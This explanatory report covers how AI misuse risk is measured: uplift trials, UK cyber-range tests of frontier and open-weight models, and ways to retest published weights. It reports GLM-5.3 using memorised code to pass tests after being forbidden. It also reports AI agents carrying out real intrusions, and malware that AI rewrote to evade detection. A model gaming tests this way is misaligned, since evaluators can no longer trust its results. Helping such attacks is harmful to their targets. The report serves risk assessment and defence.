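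Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. They also point out that models do very well on biology benchmarks, but experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a novice would not know how to ask them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so the problem wasn't simply that participants used them too little.

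### What the interval allows

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

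On a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that 28% complete it with AI. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, so AI could lower the success rate, leave it unchanged or more than double it. The estimated chance that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The interval makes a fivefold or tenfold gain very unlikely for people like these using those models. A developer who would refuse to release a model that doubled novices' success rate can't tell from this trial whether it should have withheld these models.

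In the same analysis, the ratio for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would overstate the effect, because it implies that AI nearly triples the chance of completing all three. More than half of the internet group could grow cells without AI, so there was little room to improve on that task.

The main comparison had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.7%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.32, would have required about 2,500 people in each group by the usual formula.

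The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies for free, the DNA work was simpler than in real projects, and half of the participants came from biological fields. A real novice would probably find the work harder. But the participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside their sessions and got only four hours of training in using AI. Two in five of those with AI never gave the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

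The trial also did not test current models. Most of the work relied on models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer mistakes in the kind of sequence work that their participants failed at. RAND's *Canary*, a joint programme with METR, is meant to evaluate models before release and includes biosecurity research, but its announcement contains no results.

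Even a much larger version of this trial would not show how well benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory, because participants switched freely between models and their gains can't be matched to any one model's score. Researchers would have to give each group a model with a different score and compare how far the groups got. Until someone does that, a developer whose new model scores ten points higher on a biology test can't estimate how many more people would succeed with it.

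### From isolated puzzles to a whole network

Testers can get closer to a real attack in hacking, because breaking into a network built for testing harms nobody. Many still rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, like those OpenAI used on gpt-oss, each of which tests one skill. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles lack realism and complexity and seldom simulate defenders' monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built its own cyber ranges, which Ghanem helped design.

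One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

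A success rate on puzzles can't be converted into a success rate on a network. If a model had a 73% chance of success at each of 32 steps and got only one try at each, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview did far better, presumably because many of the steps are easier than expert puzzles and it could try again after a mistake. But a model can solve many puzzles and still fail at a long task, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's ranges.

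Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With 3 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but that difference is too small to suggest that GPT-5.5 is the weaker model. Neither model finished a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. TokenFeed's *An AI Just Passed Every Cyberattack Test Britain Could Design*, a less reliable source, says that a later version of Mythos Preview has since finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

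The range had no active defenders and none of the defensive tools that companies often use, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps carried a hypothetical 5% risk of alerting someone who then shut the attack down, only about one attack in five would go unnoticed to the end, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones is unknown. AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and live incident response.

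AISI also tried models on a more realistic target, a test copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in the set-up, and found and fixed several real ones. This is good evidence that the models' skill isn't confined to artificial networks, but the people using them were engineers and security specialists.

### What this means for an unskilled attacker

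In AISI's range tests, the institute's experts explicitly directed the model to attack, set up the software around it and gave it network access. No beginner took part. The successful runs show that the 32 steps in the middle of an attack no longer require a skilled human, at least when nobody is defending the network. They don't show that an amateur could get into a company's network, arrange for a model to work on it for hours, or make money from the result.

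Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Criminals sell access to networks they have already broken into, and publicly available software now handles much of what is needed to run a model as an attacker. Anthropic goes further and writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its evidence, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), comes from operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include those of a political activist with stolen access to AI services and of several criminals working for profit, as well as a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic believes that campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

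Unlike the range, the cases involve real targets. One criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The espionage group had AI automatically revise its malicious software whenever security products recognised it, so AI also helped at least one attacker avoid detection. None of these hackers used Mythos-class models. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that real defences would have stopped a model just because the range didn't include them.

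However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases of AI-assisted attacks and says they aren't typical. It doesn't report how many similar attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It uses "uplift" to mean gains in an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it had no comparable group of hackers working without AI against which to measure those gains. Several of the criminals also seem to have been affiliates of an established extortion group rather than beginners. An experiment could settle more than another set of cases would. Researchers could randomly assign amateurs either a strong model or ordinary tools, have them try to break into a defended test network, and count how many in each group succeed.

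### Records of biological misuse

The same Anthropic report describes the biological cases that led the company to ban accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five case studies of researchers who used Claude for advanced work that could also help someone develop weapons. According to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic says the users got around its regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that one project had links to a military research institute. Others concerned bird flu and venom toxins.

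These people were scientists, so the result of the novice trial hardly applies to them. An experienced researcher already has a laboratory and can tell which of a model's suggestions are wrong. The cases are a good reason to include skilled attackers in a misuse specification for biology, even though much of the public debate is about novices.

These cases are weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic says only that the work could support weapons development, and the same experiments on bird flu might help someone design a vaccine. Hiding the purpose of the work is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country would have to get around the regional restrictions whatever they were working on. Nobody has shown that Claude gave these users anything they couldn't have found or worked out themselves. Anthropic doesn't name the people or institutions, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

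Anthropic's total of banned accounts isn't much help either, because it includes bans for violating any of the company's policies, even for use from countries it doesn't serve. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the total at 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

### Why open models leave so few records

Few comparable records exist for open-weight models. A company that hosts a model for others may keep logs, but a person running a copy at home leaves evidence only on their own machine.

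Some offenders choose open models for this reason. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), Stephen Casper says that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer them because they work offline, where moderators have few chances to intervene. If would-be poisoners or bombers think the same way, company records will mostly cover people who were careless or didn't mind the risk. A count of known cases would then make closed models look like the main source of misuse even if most of it happened on open ones.

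Interviews are one way around this problem. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security Newswire, describes Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told her that the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to improve its bombs, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. "AI gives you accuracy," said a former commander. None of these uses has yet led to the kind of catastrophe AI companies warn about. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and a tactic that worked might have worked without AI. But a benchmark of pandemic knowledge would not have measured any of these gains, because they came from many small improvements to conventional attacks.

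### Forecasts that events could contradict

Researchers can also use a forecast of a specific event to test what the scores are supposed to mean. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, will happen.

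Casper explained the group's thinking in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A major event here means an act of terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Finding a downloaded model with its refusals removed on the attackers' computers, and showing that it had helped them, would support this prediction. An attack planned through a closed service with strong filters and close monitoring of users would count against it.

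The wording matters because, after an attack, almost any closed model that had helped would look poorly safeguarded. Casper lists the protections a good service has, including trained refusals and monitoring of conversations and users. If the group named in advance the services that meet this standard, nobody could reclassify them after an attack.

The term "AI-enabled" also needs to be used carefully. Casper mentions an Indian case in which people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and then carries out an attack has used AI, but the attack might have happened anyway. To determine whether AI enabled it, investigators would have to compare what the attackers did with what they could have done without the model. This is the baseline problem again, but with a single case and no control group.

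A single attack can weaken a confident forecast more than it can support it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the first major attack will involve one of the two kinds of model Casper names, and a sceptic gives 50%. An attack involving either kind would shift the odds towards the forecaster by a factor of 1.8, while an attack involving neither would shift them towards the sceptic by a factor of 5.

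A period without attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If major attacks came once every five years on average, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of going two years without one. Casper's remark that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so no period without attacks could refute it. He was more specific about capability, and expected an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can check that forecast, but confirming it would not confirm his prediction about attacks.

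Other analysts expect a less dramatic effect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. History gives this view some support. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts that American officials feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but terrorists produced only crude ones over the next two decades. The same article argues, however, that AI and synthetic biology may make that fear realistic.

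Several years of slightly deadlier bombings and better propaganda, with no biological or major cyber attack, would favour the gradual view. A pandemic that investigators traced to a small group with little training would be strong evidence against it. Juelich, who co-wrote the Belfer paper, has already found evidence for the gradual view. Both forecasts could still be right about different years.

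The prediction about open models will be the hardest to confirm. If attackers used a closed service, the company running it could find their conversations within days, but if they ran a private copy of an open model and wiped the disk, investigators might never learn that AI was involved and so would not count the attack as AI-assisted.

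## When a misuse specification must be revised

A test result for published weights can go out of date even though the weights never change. The same weights may perform better with better software than they did in the original test.

Old results can also overstate what a model adds. Suppose a model gives a fraud ring a 10% chance of success at release, when the ring's next-best option would give it 8%. A year later, better software has raised the ring's chance with the model to 18%, but newer free models would give it 20%. The old model now exceeds a fixed limit of 15%, but it would easily stay within a limit on uplift because it no longer adds anything to the ring's other options.

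### What changes around the weights

Better agent software changes the tools in the attacker model. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security ran seven models in its own four-agent system and counted how many planted flaws each found in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 found 93% and 86% of the flaws per run. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, beat GLM-5.3. The firm tested no Anthropic models. It also didn't run the models without its system, so the result doesn't show how much the software helped. But closed models lead in most other hacking tests, so a ranking made with one set of tools may not hold with another.

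Cheaper computing lets an attacker do more with the same money and time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, rated hacking tasks by the hours a human expert would need, then measured the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks on a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks on 10 million. If the price of a token fell by four-fifths, the larger budget would cost what the smaller one did before.

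Prices already differ widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $5,000 could afford 58 attempts with Opus 4.6 or about 4,200 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro gets less far on each one.

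New training data changes the data in the attacker model, and GLM-5.3 shows how much additional training can improve a model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. The security firm Irregular tested both models on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of them. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

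Someone who tested GLM-5.2 in June could therefore have assessed the released version correctly but missed what the same base model would be able to do by August after more training. Few attackers could train a model as well as Z.ai does, so the comparison applies mainly to well-resourced attackers and to companies that retrain a model for their own reasons and publish the result.

A stronger helper model changes the attacker's access and may also change the baseline. A helper can write training data, as o3 did when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, or check the open model's answers. If the helper could do the whole job alone, the attacker's chance of success without the open model also rises. If it helps only in combination with the open model, the uplift from the open model grows.

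A tester has to state which protections an attack must beat, so new defences change the success criterion. If banks begin to delay large transfers by a day, the criterion "money leaves the firm's account" becomes harder to meet with or without the model. If the attacker uses one model at a time, a newly published rival model changes only the baseline. That can make last month's uplift figure wrong even if the attacker and the target have not changed.

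### What still holds for gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the open models, tools and cyber tests available in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

The answer to whether gpt-oss advanced open models describes what attackers could get when OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI found that on most evaluations another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. If the measurements were sound, later events can't make that finding false, but they can make it useless as a description of the present. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model than o3. Anyone able to run GLM-5.2 probably gains little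 from also having gpt-oss, though for biology this is only an inference from general ability.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach "a moving target" because it relied on a comparison with existing models and on internal frameworks, without outside oversight. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Their criticism applies more to the question about advancing open models than to the question about the High level, which OpenAI defined by what novices could do with the tools of 2021.

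A result can become outdated even if the threshold stays fixed, because training methods and agent software improve. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after robust fine-tuning with the company's "field-leading training stack", but that conclusion reflects the methods available at the time. The comparison with o3 can become outdated too, because OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High also depended on what testers could get from it in 2025.

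The cyber results need the most care. Without hints, every model in OpenAI's study scored 0% on the five simulated networks. Less than a year later, UK AISI and CAISI gave the open-weight Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

The networks are different, so the published results don't show how Kimi K3 would do on OpenAI's five. The zeros still show that gpt-oss failed those tests with a basic command line and browser, but they should no longer be taken to mean that open models could not carry out an attack from start to finish. A tester could run the old weights with newer agent software to see whether the gpt-oss result changes.

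The gpt-oss biology tests showed that testers should not mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge, and this will remain true however good later models become.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To know when a baseline will change, a developer needs to know how quickly open models catch up. The usual measure is a lag in months. In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the formula is

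lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Being three months behind does not mean being nearly as good as the best closed model today. In that analysis, using data from June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

AISI used 70 short tasks for its July 2026 measurement of hacking ability. It rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

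AISI also gave the models ten runs each at The Last Ones, a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released.

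AISI made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these tests. A developer may train a model intensively on code because customers pay for it, and hacking scores may rise as a side effect. The same model could be much further behind, or closer, in laboratory biology.

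Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general. The average lag was three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so the lag can differ greatly between skills. For cyber capabilities, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

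| Measured by | Open models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Leading open models | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | General | 3 months |
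| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models | General | 4 months |

The table doesn't settle whether the cyber gap is closing. AISI found that it narrowed up to GLM-5.2. Lee and Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, but they used different tests, and the choice of tests alone can change the measured gap a lot. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve them badly.

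Kimi K3's lag behind closed models depends on how lag is defined. The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but a rough figure can be calculated from the results on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, reached in an earlier AISI test. That would put Kimi K3 about five months behind. But the formula requires a closed model that did at least as well, which rules out Opus 4.6. The next result AISI had reported was 22 steps for Mythos Preview, announced in April, which reduces the lag to about three months. A difference of one step out of 32, well within the variation between runs, therefore changes the lag by two months.

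### Using a lag to forecast

A simple forecast of when an open model will match a closed one adds the lag to the date the closed model first showed the capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would put a matching open model between August and November 2026.

GLM-5.3 came out in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks on known browser flaws. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, so on this test the forecast came true at the early end. On Lee and Barry's broader measure, GLM-5.3 was level only with closed models from around the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones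 only three months after Mythos Preview first did, but in just one of ten attempts. Any claim that a model matches Mythos Preview therefore needs a named test and success rate.

AISI said its measurement could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One reason for caution is that the pace of progress at the frontier keeps changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

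The same lag means a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster. If closed models double their task length every d months and open models follow L months behind, the closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a six-month lag, the factor is about 1.7 when the doubling time is 8 months and 2.4 when it is 4.7 months. The gap in what the models can do can therefore grow while the lag stays at six months, and a developer who hears only that the lag is unchanged might miss this.

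Open models also depend on closed ones in ways that could stop working. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A model trained partly on a closed model's answers may not learn skills that the closed model doesn't demonstrate publicly. Better protection against distillation could lengthen open models' lag, while a new training method could shorten it. The forecast also assumes that somebody will publish the weights. Only a few companies produce the leading open models, and any of them could keep its next one closed.

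Even a correct forecast of when a capability will arrive applies only to attackers with the best hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. For an amateur with one such card, a capability seen in closed models in April 2026 might therefore arrive closer to April 2027 than August 2026.

### A procedure for revision

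A misuse specification should carry a version number and a date, and so should everything it mentions. The phrase "an attacker with an agent and a strong open model" means something different every few months, so the specification should name the agent software and its version, the comparison models, the number of attempts, the token budget and the prices. A model's name isn't always enough to identify it. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between April and May, apparently because AISI had received a newer version under the same name.

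When testers revise a result, they should keep the old one. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a ranking of models by hacking ability from the consultancy Booz Allen, reproduces its original report unchanged and adds newer tests in an addendum, which supersedes the old rankings where noted. Readers can therefore see what the firm believed at each date and assess whether its earlier judgements were any good.

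The specification should also list events that trigger a retest, since a calendar alone would be too slow. The most cyber-capable open model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 had taken the lead by September, so an annual review could have missed two changes of baseline. Sensible triggers include:

- a new open model that beats the comparison models and runs on hardware the attacker could afford
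- agent software or a training method that clearly improves another model of similar size
- a large fall in the price of running or retraining the model
- a change in the defences that the attack has to beat
- a real attack in which the model, or a close relative, seems to have helped.

A set date for retesting is still useful as a backstop, because small improvements can add up without any one of them setting off a trigger. Testers could start by running the old weights with new software on a few dozen tasks, and repeat the full malicious fine-tuning only if the score rises by more than an amount they chose beforehand.

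Some tests must stay the same, or nobody can tell whether a change in results comes from the models or the questions. Irregular's results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are informative because both models were tested on the same benchmark. AISI used 70 tasks from its newer set of 96 to compare the results with older ones, then checked that the full set gave the same matches between open and closed models.

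A fixed test stops measuring the differences between strong models once they all pass it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite. A model may also pass a test partly by recalling code from its training data. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept using memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it. Help Net Security notes that cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code before the test began.

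Testers should therefore introduce new, unpublished tasks before the old ones stop being useful, and run several models on both sets to relate the scores. Rerunning an old model with new software also helps explain a change in scores. If the old model scores 10% with the old software and 18% with the new, the software accounts for the 8 points. If a newer model scores 30% with the new software, the model accounts for the other 12. A tester who had only the 10% and the 30% could not tell how much of the gain people with the old weights could also get.

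Testers can't retest every old release. An attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has little reason to use a weaker model of the same size, so testers should concentrate on the best open model for each class of hardware, which for laptops may be a year old.

### What developers' frameworks promise

Developers' published policies contain some revision rules, but these mostly concern the next model. The exception in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows for revision after one kind of change in the baseline, a rival's high-risk release. It doesn't commit OpenAI to retesting gpt-oss when someone invents better agent software.

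Meta versions its policy and replaced it in April 2026. It had released Code World Model under the older policy, so the model's approval is based on a standard that Meta no longer uses. A full revision procedure would require Meta to say whether the model would pass the new standard and whether the assumption that attackers are not experts in language models still holds.

Outdated assessments matter more under the European code of practice, because it allows a developer to do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. If the reference model's assessment has expired, the error carries over to the new model's assessment. Regulators could require developers to retest the reference model with current tools before relying on it. The closest thing to an expiry date was NIST's advice to state how long red-team results should hold, which NIST dropped from its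 guideline.

Companies also have little incentive to go beyond these rules. A developer that retests an old open model may discover that it published something dangerous, which will bring bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. It also can't fix the problem by switching the model off. Government institutes and independent researchers are better placed to retest these models, and they don't need the developer's permission because the weights are open.

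### Why retest a model nobody can recall

One objection to retesting is that it comes too late. If testers find in 2027 that a model released in 2025 can help amateurs plan an attack, attackers who already downloaded it will still have their copies.

The result can still change the next release. Suppose that before release, testers estimated that a determined attacker could reach 20% on some task, and a year later people with better tools reached 30% using the same weights. The developer would learn that its estimate was about 10 points too low and could leave a larger margin next time. Setting that margin would take retests of more than one model, though ten might be enough. Without retests, a developer cannot learn whether its worst-case estimates are accurate. Retesting matters even more when a developer plans to build its next model on the same base, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

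Defenders can also use the result. Firefox publishes the code for some security fixes before its users receive them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from the people who have downloaded it, but a browser maker can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A test of the previous year's open models would have given it less reason to do so quickly.

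AISI makes a similar case for measuring the lag, which defenders can use to estimate how long they have before a capability now behind a company's safeguards becomes available without those safeguards. Four months' warning is enough for a hospital that needs three months to update its systems, but a hospital that needs a year has to start before any closed model shows the capability.

Warnings can also reduce the number of new copies. The UK AI Security Institute notes that, besides halting downloads, a developer can offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the old model sooner. Both measures work better on honest users than on attackers, who have no reason to switch, but they may still reduce the number of products built on a model that turned out to be easy to abuse.

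Publishing a bad result shows attackers which old model to download and which new tools to combine it with. Testers can reduce this risk by telling the affected companies first and leaving the method out of the public version, as security researchers often do with software flaws. A software maker can usually repair its product before the details come out. But with an open model, thousands of other organizations, such as banks, browser makers and DNA suppliers, have to make the repairs, and some will still be unprepared when the warning becomes public.

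Events may also force a reassessment before the next scheduled test. In October 2026, a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". In response, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert re-examined his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign of "the system working", since more people were trying to patch the internet. A surge of disclosures is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are finding the flaws first, and a count of flaws doesn't distinguish the effect of open models from that of closed ones. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks on the open models available before and after October could at least show testers whether the models had changed.
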